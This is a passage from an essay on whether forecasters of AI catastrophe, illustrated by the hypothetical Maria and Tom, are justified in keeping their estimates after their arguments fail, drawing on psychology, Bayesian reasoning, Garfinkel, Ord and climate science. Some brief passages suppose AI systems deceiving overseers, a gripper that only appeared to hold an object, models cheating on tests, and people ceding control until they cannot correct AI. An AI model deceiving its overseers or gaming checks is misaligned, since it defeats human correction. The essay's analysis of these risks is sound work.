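Dumbfounding also occurs outside taboos about sex and corpses. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four stories to 42 Chinese students and 181 Indian participants. At least once, 21 of the Chinese students and 89 of the Indian participants said that an act was wrong but that they could think of no reason. Among the Indian participants, this was most common (26%) for pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and least common (11%) for Heinz. A set of lecture notes, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, criticises Royzman for leaving out the comparison with Heinz, on which the original study depended. The Indian results support that comparison, but the Chinese rates for Heinz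 (19%) and the siblings (17%) were about the same.

These rates may be too high. Participants chose from three answers on a screen, and anyone who claimed to have a reason then had to type it, so some may have denied having one to avoid the effort. The rates also may not apply to catastrophe estimates, which are judgments about what will happen, not about right and wrong. McHugh and colleagues tested only moral judgments, though they expect that people can be dumbfounded about other kinds too.

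### Causes that people cannot report

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects evidence on how well people know the causes of their own judgments. Its title reverses Polanyi's remark. In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all denied it.

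Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but most did not realise that he had given them the idea.

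In both experiments, people did not know what had influenced them. Maier's participants had picked up a useful clue, while the shoppers had responded to something irrelevant. Maria's impression may therefore come from ten years of careful observation, or from the fact that most of her friends are worried. Tom's may come from a good sense of history, or from working with people who laugh at predictions of doom. Neither can tell which by introspection, so their sincere denials that money or friendship influenced them are weak evidence.

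Other psychologists think Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly well if they speak while working on a problem instead of explaining their thinking afterwards. If they are right, notes Maria made while forming her estimate in 2016 would be better evidence of its basis than anything she remembers in 2026.

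People can also keep a belief after losing all their evidence for it. Royzman and colleagues recount a 1980 experiment in which the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross showed some people cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and showed others cases suggesting the opposite. The researchers then completely discredited the cases, but this barely changed what people believed.

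The two groups had come to opposite beliefs, so they could not both have been relying on sound tacit evidence. They also probably had no personal stake in what makes a good firefighter. A belief that persists after its arguments are gone may therefore reflect inertia rather than hidden knowledge or a hidden motive.

### When a hunch deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who was famous for studying the errors of intuition, and Klein, who had mostly studied its successes, set out to find where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most things. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The same signs must regularly come before the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not,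 however experienced, because the outcomes are too irregular. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed remarkably good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

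Nobody has had useful feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It has not happened, and if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. Years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence. If Maria's 20% risk in 2016 had been spread evenly over the years to 2100, she should have put the chance of getting through the first ten years safely at about 97%. Tom, at 1%, should have put it at about 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore barely favour Tom's estimate, and they favour it even less if most of the danger comes later, when AI is more powerful.

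Some worried people have had good feedback on narrower questions. An engineer who suspects that a model is cheating on a test can often find out within days. Kahneman and Klein call skill that covers only some parts of a person's work "fractionated expertise", and they note that experts often do not notice where it ends. The engineer may have an excellent feel for what a model will do next week, but this does not show that the engineer has any feel for what will happen to humanity by 2100.

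Sceptics who rely on their sense of how slowly the world changes have had a different kind of feedback. Tom has seen many predictions of sudden transformation fail, and he is right to take those failures into account. But the predictions were about other technologies, so their failure supports his scepticism only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter, which Maria would deny.

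Tom's feel for slow change has already misled him about how soon dangerous AI would arrive, and Maria's impression led her to expect a jump that she no longer expects. If these predictions came from their hunches, as the reply from tacit evidence requires, the failure of the predictions is evidence against the hunches as well as the arguments.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern accuracy, and a person with an untrained hunch can still be honest. Maria and Tom can therefore use tacit evidence to answer the charge that their beliefs are motivated, even if that evidence gives nobody else a reason to adopt their estimates.

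### What is left for the listener

Kahneman and Klein also describe experienced nurses who could sometimes tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, but at first could not say how. A doctor who doubts such a nurse can wait for the test, and after twenty cases will know how far to trust her without understanding what she sees. Researchers eventually helped the nurses describe the signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Other people could then learn and check them.

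As long as Maria's evidence is tacit, a listener cannot examine it or check whether it overlaps with what they already know. If ten of her colleagues share her impression, the listener cannot tell whether they formed it independently or picked it up from one another. Tom can appeal to an opposite impression of his own, and a conclusion-first reasoner could also sincerely appeal to an impression.

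The listener therefore has to rely on the speaker's record. If Maria has predicted what AI models would do and how companies would respond better than Tom has, the listener has good reason to trust her about next year's models and weaker reason to trust her about the year 2100. If she has no such record, the listener has only her arguments, and she has already said that her estimate does not depend on them.

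## The reply from independent reasons and offsetting evidence

Maria can give two replies that don't rely on an impression she can't explain. She can say that her 20% depended on her arguments, but that she had several in 2016, so losing the one about a sudden jump made little difference. Or she can say that the loss lowered her estimate, and that other things she learned in those ten years raised it again.

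These replies differ in what happened to the estimate, though people often conflate them. With independent reasons, the estimate barely moved, while with offsetting evidence it moved and happened to come back.

### A table with five legs

A belief is overdetermined if a person holds it for several reasons and fewer would be enough to sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the four corner legs or the middle leg alone would hold the table up. Similarly, a person may base a belief on two good reasons, either of which would be enough alone.

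This causes trouble for the obvious way to find out what a belief rests on, which is to ask whether the person would still hold it without a particular reason. The table stays up if we remove either the middle leg or the corner legs, so neither seems to have been supporting it. The dispositional account that Bondy describes, which is close to the stability test, has the same fault. Someone with two sufficient reasons would keep the belief after losing either one, so on that account it rests on neither.

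The philosopher Kevin McCain's theory of what beliefs rest on, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers, suggests a better question: would the reasons being tested be enough to sustain the belief without its other direct causes? To test the middle leg this way, we would first take away the corner legs. In Maria's case, we would ask whether the sudden jump would have raised her estimate if it had been her only argument.

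An observer can also wait until every reason a person gave has failed. If the person's estimate still hasn't changed, it must rest on something else. Overdetermination is therefore a good reply when one argument has failed, but a poor one once all of them have failed.

Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is a harder case. The lawyer believes his client is innocent because he trusts the tarot cards. He also has sound reasoning for the client's innocence, but his wish to think the killer has been caught keeps it from persuading him by itself. He would therefore hold the belief without the reasoning, but not without the cards. The reasoning seems to contribute nothing to his belief, yet Lehrer thought it could give him knowledge. Most philosophers would accept this only if the belief rested on the reasoning.

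The philosopher Marshall Swain tried to explain how the lawyer's belief could rest on the reasoning. He called the reasoning a "pseudo-overdeterminant", meaning roughly that it did not cause the belief but would have if the actual cause had been missing. Suppose the lawyer had never trusted the cards but had still found the reasoning and believed the client was innocent. He could not have had his overpowering wish, because it would have prevented the belief, and without the wish the reasoning would have convinced him. Swain concluded that the lawyer's actual belief rests on the reasoning too.

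Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's account with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long each swing takes. Her belief about the swing time rests on her belief about the length, not the reverse. But if she had never measured the pendulum and still held both beliefs, she could have worked out the length from the swing time. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the swing time, even though she calculated the swing time from the length.

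That makes Swain's account a risky way to defend a fixed estimate. A conclusion-first reasoner works out arguments from a conclusion, much as the student works out the swing from the length, and the account might count those arguments as a basis for the conclusion.

Maria needs only the table, which shows that a belief can survive the loss of a reason it really rested on. A belief can also move from one basis to another without being given up in between. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone concludes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from the premises that he was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries. The person later sees that this doesn't follow, but by then has come to believe that everyone who wins the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and Neruda won it.

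But a catastrophe estimate can take any value from 0% to 100%, whereas a table either stands or falls, and the person either believes that Neruda was a great poet or does not. If an argument gave Maria's estimate any support, we should expect the estimate to drop at least a little when she gives up that argument.

### How far the estimate should fall

Suppose Maria sees five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance of happening by 2100 whether or not the others happen. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, which leaves a 22.6% chance of disaster. If she learns that one route is closed, the chance of disaster falls to 18.5%, and if a second is closed, it falls to 14.3%.

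If the routes are independent, Maria's estimate should therefore fall slightly after a loss rather than stay fixed. If she rounds to the nearest 10%, she will say 20% both before and after the first loss, but she should say 10% after the second.

The fall is small only because the routes are equally likely. If one route had a 15% chance and the other four had 2.3% each, the total would again be about 22.6%, but removing the main route would cut it to about 9%. Someone who has spent years stressing one danger above the rest can't easily claim that it made up only a fifth of the total risk.

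Several reasons can also be several pieces of evidence for the same event, in which case losing one has a larger effect on the estimate. Suppose Maria started at 10% and reached 20% because of two independent arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5. If she loses one, her odds fall by a factor of 1.5, which takes her to about 14%. Her odds would fall by the same factor however many other independent arguments she had, because independent pieces of evidence don't make up for one another.

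Maria's actual arguments fit neither pattern, because AI cannot both jump suddenly and improve step by step. When she stopped expecting a jump, she had to expect gradual progress instead. If she had thought in 2016 that each carried a 20% risk, she could stay at 20% now. But she said then that a jump was dangerous because it would leave nobody time to correct a faulty system. If she thought the two were equally likely, and put the risk at 30% with a jump and 10% without one, her estimate should have fallen from 20% to 10%.

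Scott Alexander gives a real estimate with separate parts in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He considers the first AI systems to pass a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He sees a 20% chance that these systems will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that things go permanently wrong in some other way, such as through a regime with abhorrent values or an engineered disease. Assuming that an AI that wants to eliminate humanity succeeds, the total risk is 44%. If he became convinced that no AI would want this, his total should fall, but only to 30%.

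Sceptics more often rely on safeguards than on routes. Alexander thinks of many ways for people to succeed, and writes that "misalignment needs to survive all of them". Suppose Tom believes a catastrophe would happen only if four independent safeguards all failed, and each fails one time in three. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 81, or 1.2%. If he learns that one of them doesn't work, the chance rises to 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

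Tom's estimate has tripled, while Maria's fell by only about a fifth when one of her five routes closed. The chances of disaster along separate routes roughly add up, but the chances of getting past separate safeguards multiply. A sceptic who relies on several safeguards therefore has less justification for keeping the same estimate after losing one than a worried person has after losing one of many routes, even though the sceptic's estimate should change by fewer percentage points.

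At least one sceptic has committed in advance to visibly changing their view if an argument fails, which most people on either side have not done. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges agrees that having many arguments is not a merit in itself, and so includes only arguments that overlap little or not at all. If any one of them proved wrong, segyges thinks, the case for inevitable doom would become considerably stronger.

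### Measuring change in odds

When an estimate is close to 0% or 100%, a large change in the odds barely changes the percentage. Suppose a person starts at even odds and has three independent arguments for catastrophe, each with a Bayes factor of 20. The odds become 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.99%. If one argument fails, the odds fall to 400 to 1, or 99.75%. The chance of survival is then 20 times higher, but the estimate has fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

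The same loss would be impossible to miss in the middle of the scale, as the table shows.

| Estimate before | Estimate after the odds fall by a factor of 20 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.75% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 49% | 46 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 45 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.95 |

Someone who says "more than 99%" on two occasions may have gone from odds of 8,000 to 1 down to 100 to 1 in between. A sceptic who says "less than 1%" both times may have moved just as far in the other direction. Neither has shown that their estimate stayed fixed or that it responded to anything.

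When an estimate is low, a change of a few percentage points can also be a real change of mind. The post *My AI vibes are shifting* describes an estimate that dropped from about 5% to about 1%. The drop is only four percentage points, but it cut the odds by a factor of about 5, as a fall from 50% to 16% would. Robins raised his estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a sixfold increase in the odds.

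Anyone who applies the stability test should therefore measure the change in odds, because the test concerns how a person responds to losing an argument, and a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. This holds even though the difference between 99.99% and 99.75% may not matter to someone deciding what to do about AI. The tester also needs an exact figure from anyone whose estimate is close to 0% or 100%.

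### How often evidence cancels out

According to the second reply, the lost argument may have mattered a great deal, but new evidence made up for it. How likely this is depends on how much the person's estimate usually moves.

The natural logarithm of the odds is a convenient measure because it turns multiplication into addition. Doubling the odds and halving them become equal steps in opposite directions. A change of 1 on this scale multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, and a change of 0.2 multiplies or divides them by about 1.2.

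Suppose that in one episode Maria loses an argument and also learns other things, and that the net change in the log-odds of her estimate follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If her estimate starts at 20%, it has about a two in three chance of ending between 8% and 40%. The chance that its log-odds end within 0.2 of where they started, which means an estimate between 17% and 23%, is about 16%. The chance of a change that small in each of three independent episodes is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

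Centring the curve on zero favours her, because losing an argument for catastrophe should by itself lower her estimate. If we centre it on a fall of 1 instead, her chance of staying within 0.2 drops from 16% to about 10%.

The standard deviation is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If we halve it to 0.5, her chance of staying within 0.2 is 31% for one episode and 3% for three in a row. Halving it again raises those chances to 58% and 19%. Offsetting is therefore most believable when each episode changes little. But in that case the lost argument can't have mattered much either, and a fixed estimate needs little explanation.

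A nearly unchanged estimate also becomes more likely when the same event brings evidence on both sides. Suppose the release of a powerful AI model has one effect that raises Maria's estimate and another that lowers it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two effects are unrelated, her estimate has about an 11% chance of staying within 0.2 of its starting value. If a large effect in one direction usually comes with a large effect in the other (a correlation of −0.9), the chance is about 35%.

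Tom can also use this reply. The models that showed him dangerous AI might be only a few years away also gave him his first chance to see whether people could control such systems, so one argument failed just as evidence for another became available. He still has to explain why the new evidence was as strong as the old argument, which had cut his odds by a factor of 11.

### One person whose changes cancelled

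The philosopher Toby Ord has described such a balance in his own views. In his book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he reviewed what had changed since he wrote the book.

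Five years before the talk, the leading systems were agents that learned to beat opponents at games. By 2024, they were language models, which are not agents unless people make them into agents. Ord said the scenario he had focused on in the book, which came from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, therefore no longer directly applied, and he called this "a big deal". Language models had also been trained on so much human writing that the problem was now how to make AI care about human values rather than how to teach it about them. Ord thought their abilities might plateau near human level because they were learning from human text.

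On the other side, language models needed so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories had come to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly. Microsoft and Google had begun to race each other. Ord worried that this would lead to riskier releases and make it harder to stop if a system seemed too dangerous. But governments had started to act. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety.

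Ord judged the shift to language models mixed, the racing bad and the improved governance good. For AI, he saw "lots of changes, but no clear direction for the overall risk". Several of the opposing changes had a common cause. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 and the models that soon followed intensified the race and also alarmed the public and governments.

His account is better than just saying that everything balanced. He named the argument that had weakened, admitted that it was important, and listed changes in both directions. But he did not say how much each change affected his estimate, and a conclusion-first reasoner could also list changes in both directions.

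Ord's rounding matters more than his list. He said that he had usually rounded his estimates to the nearest factor of 10 and that none had moved very far. With that rounding, "1 in 10" covers about 3% to 32%, so someone who started at exactly 10% and went through one episode with a standard deviation of 1 would still say "1 in 10" about 81% of the time. Ord's estimate for pandemics was 1 in 30, which suggests that he sometimes used finer steps. With steps of 1 in 3, 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, the figure falls to about 48%.

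Coarse rounding makes an unchanged estimate much less suspicious. Suppose, as before, that an observer sees a 30% chance that a forecaster is reasoning conclusion-first, and thinks that such forecasters keep their estimate 90% of the time. If forecasters who follow the arguments would keep theirs only 16% of the time, an unchanged estimate raises that chance to 71%. If they round as coarsely as Ord does, the chance rises only to between 32% and 45%.

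Ord was still separating the dangers in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin (2026). He said that AI systems improving themselves would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He thought even a temporary speed-up could increase the risk in at least four ways. His worry about self-improving AI therefore does not depend on an explosion, but he should still worry less than someone who also expects one.

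New reasons for more concern and new reasons for less often fail to cancel out. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a researcher who began a PhD in 2018 describes giving up the belief that AI would take off very fast. This made the researcher more concerned about misuse, because slower progress leaves people more time to misuse powerful systems. The researcher also came to expect human-level AI by about 2035 instead of the 2050s, which would alarm many people. Yet the researcher's catastrophe estimate fell substantially, partly because many more people were working on safety and partly because simple, improvised methods of controlling AI had worked better than expected.

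We can't use such accounts to estimate how often changes cancel out. People whose views have shifted have more reason to write about it than people who ended up where they started, so offsetting is probably more common than it looks from published accounts.

### Nuclear weapons before 1945

In his post, Ngo defends having several different reasons for worry by using a comparison with nuclear weapons, which he credits to the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, he wrote, people could have worried that someone would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that a chain reaction would grow much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics within or between countries. He suspected that other worries that now seem silly could have seemed credible at the time. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s would have been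 right to be afraid even if they disagreed about what to fear.

Physicists working on the first atomic bomb considered the most extreme form of the third worry, that the explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Someone who held all four worries and then learned that this could not happen would still have had good reason to fear nuclear weapons, but slightly less than before. The comparison shows that a varied set of reasons can support a sound conclusion, but it does not strengthen the case for leaving an estimate unchanged.

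The example of nuclear weapons also does not support any particular number. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons in the next 100 years at 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. People can have several good reasons to fear a technology and still think the worst outcome is unlikely. The example was also chosen in hindsight. A fair comparison would include technologies that people feared for many different reasons and that turned out to be harmless.

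Ngo thought it might be natural for a subject as complicated as superintelligent AI to attract many lines of argument, but he concluded that the field was "still confused about the very problem we are facing". Both remarks seem right. Varied arguments are normal in a young field, so they are a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but they should make us more cautious about very high estimates.

One reason not to add these arguments together at full strength is that the researchers who made them often reject one another's. Ngo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the claim that AI would improve in a sudden leap. Christiano also argued that competition would push companies and countries to hand more and more control to AI systems until people could no longer correct them.

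A few unlikely but independent routes to catastrophe can add up to a substantial risk, but not to near-certainty. Five routes with a 5% chance each are enough for an estimate above 20%. To reach 99% with five equally likely routes, each would need a chance of about 60%, so at least one argument must make catastrophe more likely than not by itself. Sceptics can reach extremely low estimates more easily, since five independent safeguards that each fail a quarter of the time would bring the risk down to about 0.1%. But that figure holds only if the safeguards are independent, and a single cause, such as a company in a hurry, could disable several of them at once.

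## The reply that a sound core survives repair

Maria can also deny that she changed her mind about anything important. In 2016 she expected a sudden jump in AI ability, and in 2026 she expects people to hand over control step by step. But she may say she has worried all along that people will build machines more capable than themselves and may fail to give those machines goals that match their own. The jump and the handover are two accounts of how that could end badly, and she repaired the first when it turned out to be wrong.

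This reply appeals to a shared core, a general argument that several detailed arguments have in common and that can survive when one of them fails. If Maria based her estimate on the core, the failure of one detailed argument gave her little reason to change it. Unlike the lieutenant in the burning house, she can also state her reason, so other people can examine it.

### What remains when the details go

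Ngo came to see much of his own list this way. In a note he later added to his 2019 post, he wrote that three of his six arguments, and part of a fourth, were facets of one "second species" argument. People control the world more than any other species does because of their intelligence. If they build AI agents that are more intelligent than they are and have goals that conflict with their own, they may lose that control. This argument covers the danger of insatiable AI, the difficulty of giving an AI the intended goal, and the risks of systems built by familiar methods. Ngo also stopped treating one of the six, the worry that perhaps no human would behave well with enough power, as an AI safety problem.

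If the arguments are facets of a single argument, they are not independent reasons, and a good objection to the core would defeat them all. Someone who defends a fixed estimate by pointing to a shared core therefore can't also count the same arguments as separate support for it.

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned to the core argument after losing confidence in the details. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published an interview with him as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. By "classic" he meant the arguments that Yudkowsky and others developed mainly in the mid-2000s and that Bostrom presented most fully in his book *Superintelligence*. These arguments had drawn Garfinkel into the field, but he now doubted several of their steps. He saw no good reason to expect one system to leap far ahead of all others. He also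 rejected the inference that an advanced AI will probably have a harmful goal because most possible goals are harmful. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but that this is a bad way to predict what aeroplanes will be like.

A reader then asked Garfinkel in writing whether the old arguments had a correct "intuitive core". He suggested that if people create AI systems that are more powerful than they are and have different goals, the result would be bad because people could not stop them, and that subtle but important differences in goals might be hard to rule out. This core does not include a sudden leap, and Garfinkel thought the classic arguments shared it with newer ones, such as Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*.

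Garfinkel was not sure that anyone could turn the core into a rigorous argument. He said he would probably still feel there was something to the intuition even if the newer arguments also turned out to have major problems. In effect, he was saying in advance that his concern did not rest on the newer arguments. The core explains why he kept worrying, but it did not keep his estimate fixed. He had already cut it by about a factor of ten when he lost confidence in the classic arguments.

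The reader proposed a more charitable history, in which the early writers had a vague but correct picture and later ones filled it in, as happens in a young science. On this view, the early writers were right that progress would eventually be very fast, and wrong only in taking this to mean that one system would make a sudden leap. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought that some of the old premises were true but far from sufficient, and that the sudden leap might simply be false. When Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about the leap, both expected growth to become much faster, but they disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. Since Hanson already accepted the general claim that growth would speed up, Yudkowsky was defending the more specific claim of a sudden leap, which makes it hard to say afterwards that the general claim was all he needed.

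Hanson has also challenged the core. He read Christiano's essay as describing a version of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone hires an agent whose interests differ from their own, such as a mechanic who recommends repairs the car doesn't need. Hanson objected that nothing in the economic research on such problems suggests that smarter agents are worse. Christiano replied, but the exchange went little further. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that a question this important deserved more than a ten-minute blog post and a five-minute criticism of it.

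Hanson's objection matters more than another attack on the sudden leap because it applies to every version of the argument. It is not decisive, though, because the mechanics and doctors in the economic research are bound by laws and can lose their customers, while the core argument concerns agents that nobody can dismiss.

Even a sound core does not determine a number. Maria might have reasoned in 2016 that there was a 50% chance of people building AI more powerful than themselves by 2100, a 50% chance that its goals would conflict badly with theirs, and an 80% chance that nobody would correct the fault in time. Together these give 20%. The first two steps belong to the core, but she based the third on the sudden jump. If she would have put that step at 30% without a jump, her estimate should have dropped to 7.5%, even though she still believed all of the core.

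### A theorem that outlived its proof

In the interview, Garfinkel compared the classic arguments to a published mathematical proof in which a reader finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. These flaws don't show that the theorem is false. Someone may be able to repair the proof by dropping or replacing the assumption and filling in the steps, but until then the theorem is unproven. Garfinkel concluded that people should put a lot of effort into finding out whether the danger is real, without treating it as settled. He said he would be just as uneasy if the case for climate change depended on a few blog posts and one book that many people had moved away from.

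The four colour theorem shows how such a case can turn out. In 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries shared a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and imagined colouring all the other countries first. If the neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free for the last country. If there were four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order, he followed the chain of red and green countries that started at the red neighbour. If the chain didn't reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green along it, which turned the red neighbour green and freed red for the last country. If it did, it cut the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so he could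 swap blue and yellow instead.

When a country had five neighbours, Kempe's proof sometimes needed two colour swaps. In 1890, Percy Heawood produced a map on which either swap works alone, but making both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. Heawood could not repair the proof, though he used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They kept Kempe's plan but replaced his single country with a list of nearly 2,000 small groups of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of these groups, and used a computer to show that it could not contain any of them. This was the sort of repair Garfinkel had in mind, and it took 86 years.

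In the meantime, mathematicians had other grounds for believing the theorem. One map that needed five colours would have refuted it, and nobody could find one. In 1922, Philip Franklin proved that four colours are enough for every map of up to 25 countries, and by 1970 others had raised the limit to 39. Heawood's result also meant that Guthrie could be wrong by at most one colour.

Someone who was 80% sure of the theorem in 1878, because of all the maps people had tried, might have become 99% sure after reading Kempe's proof. When the proof failed in 1890, they should have gone back to about 80%, because they had lost only the support the proof had added. If they had stayed at 99%, Appel and Haken's later proof would have shown that they were right about the theorem, but not that they'd had good reason to be so sure.

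The core of the argument about AI has much less independent support. Anyone who doubted the four colour theorem could test it by trying to colour a new map, but nobody can build superhuman AI many times and count how often it causes a catastrophe.

People can also easily forget the arguments that nobody repaired. In 1880, Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof of the four colour theorem. It assumed that on any map of a certain kind, you can trace a closed route along the borders that passes through every meeting point exactly once. The assumption looked right, but in 1946 William Tutte found a map with no such route. Tait's conclusion was correct, but the eventual proof did not use his false premise. In 1900, a mathematician who trusted both men's conclusion could not have known which of the two arguments was worth repairing.

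### The sceptics' core

Tom can defend his 1% in the same way. He once said dangerous AI was a century away, and he now says it will be easy to control. He may say that both claims rest on the belief that the world changes slowly enough for people to find and correct the faults in a new technology.

Garfinkel argues that if AI improves gradually, people will see minor versions of a fault before they see disastrous ones. He gives the example of a robotic gripper whose developers noticed that it only appeared to be holding an object. Even if AI systems got away with deception 90% of the time, he says, people would catch some of them once there were many. The chance that fifty independent attempts would all go unnoticed is only about 0.5%. He therefore found it hard to imagine an AI becoming able to destroy the world before anyone had noticed that such systems tend to deceive people.

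He also says that this reasoning is weaker the more sudden progress is. This is a problem for Tom, because his mistake about when dangerous AI would arrive also counts against his core belief that the world changes slowly. Maria's mistake did less damage to her core belief, which does not depend on how fast AI improves.

People can also notice a fault without correcting it. Garfinkel's own example is climate change, which people saw coming and still have not dealt with adequately. Another is leaded petrol, which American companies began to sell in 1923. Within two years, workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning, yet Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021. People did eventually make petrol safer, as Tom's core implies, but a correction that took nearly a century would come too late if the fault were in an AI that was taking control.

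The record of past technologies is also weaker evidence for a figure of 1% than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of something when you start with no idea how often it happens. If it has never happened in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). To reach 1%, Tom would need 98 earlier technologies that could have ended humanity and did not. If he can think of only ten, the rule gives about 8%. Bicycles and refrigerators don't count because they could never have killed everyone. The list also can't include a technology that did kill everyone, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

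Tom may know things about AI that the rule leaves out, such as how well developers have controlled their models so far. But then his move from 8% to 1% depends on that knowledge, and he has to defend it in detail.

### Forty years at 1.5 to 4.5°C

Estimates of climate sensitivity stayed almost unchanged for decades while the research behind them changed radically. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979, a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

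The committee had results from two early climate models, one giving 2°C and the other 4°C. According to RealClimate's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), it took the average, 3°C, and added half a degree for error at either end of the range. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) describes a less crude method. The committee looked closely at how processes missing from the models could raise or lower the answer, then decided to keep the average and allow for a large uncertainty. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) points out that the committee did not say how likely the true value was to lie in the range.

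Over the following decades, researchers built better models and learned to estimate climate sensitivity from temperature records and from the climates of the distant past. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, gave the range as 1.5 to 4.5°C in each of its first three assessments.

In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device". They argued that scientists could keep the numbers while their ideas changed because the numbers' meaning was flexible. Lahn summarises their history in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare one model with another, so the range described how much the models differed. Reports for governments then used the range as shorthand for how much warming to expect. By 1995, people were treating it as a measurable property of the climate, and the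 IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, made it one of his main messages to the first UN climate conference in Berlin.

The meaning changed again in 2013, when the IPCC attached a probability of at least 66% to the same two numbers. Anyone applying the stability test to the 1979 and 2013 reports would therefore find the same figures but different claims.

Some climate scientists had the same suspicion as the critics. One aim of the IPCC's *Workshop on Climate Sensitivity* (2004) was to start an objective check on whether the range was still appropriate. Several new models gave values between 2.6 and 4.0°C, a narrower spread than the previous generation's 2.0 to 5.1°C. One group asked whether "peer pressure" played any role in these numbers. It noted that modellers do not adjust their models in advance to reach a chosen sensitivity, but thought it was too early to conclude that the range had narrowed.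 This caution was justified, because a later generation of models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C.

The range may also have stayed fixed for innocent reasons. Sherwood and Forest say that the IPCC is allowed to review research but not do its own, which limited how it could combine results. As more estimates appeared, those based on historical temperatures were lower than those from models and ancient climates, and the IPCC repeated the old range. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* quotes a scientist who said that knowledge had improved, but that scientists had also come to understand the uncertainty better, which hid the improvement.

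This second defence requires a coincidence. Combining three independent and equally precise measurements divides the uncertainty by √3, or about 1.7. If Charney's margin of 1.5°C on either side of 3°C had been right for the evidence of 1979, three lines of evidence of that quality would have cut it to about 0.9°C. For the margin to still be 1.5°C after such an improvement, the right margin in 1979 must have been about 2.6°C. The committee could easily have been overconfident, since it had only two models to go on, but its overconfidence would have had to match the later gain in precision almost exactly.

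Settling the matter required formally combining the evidence, which Sherwood and 24 co-authors did in 2020. They used three lines of evidence: how clouds and other processes respond to warming, how much the planet has warmed since industrialisation, and how temperatures changed in the distant past. They then asked how likely all this evidence would be under each possible value of climate sensitivity.

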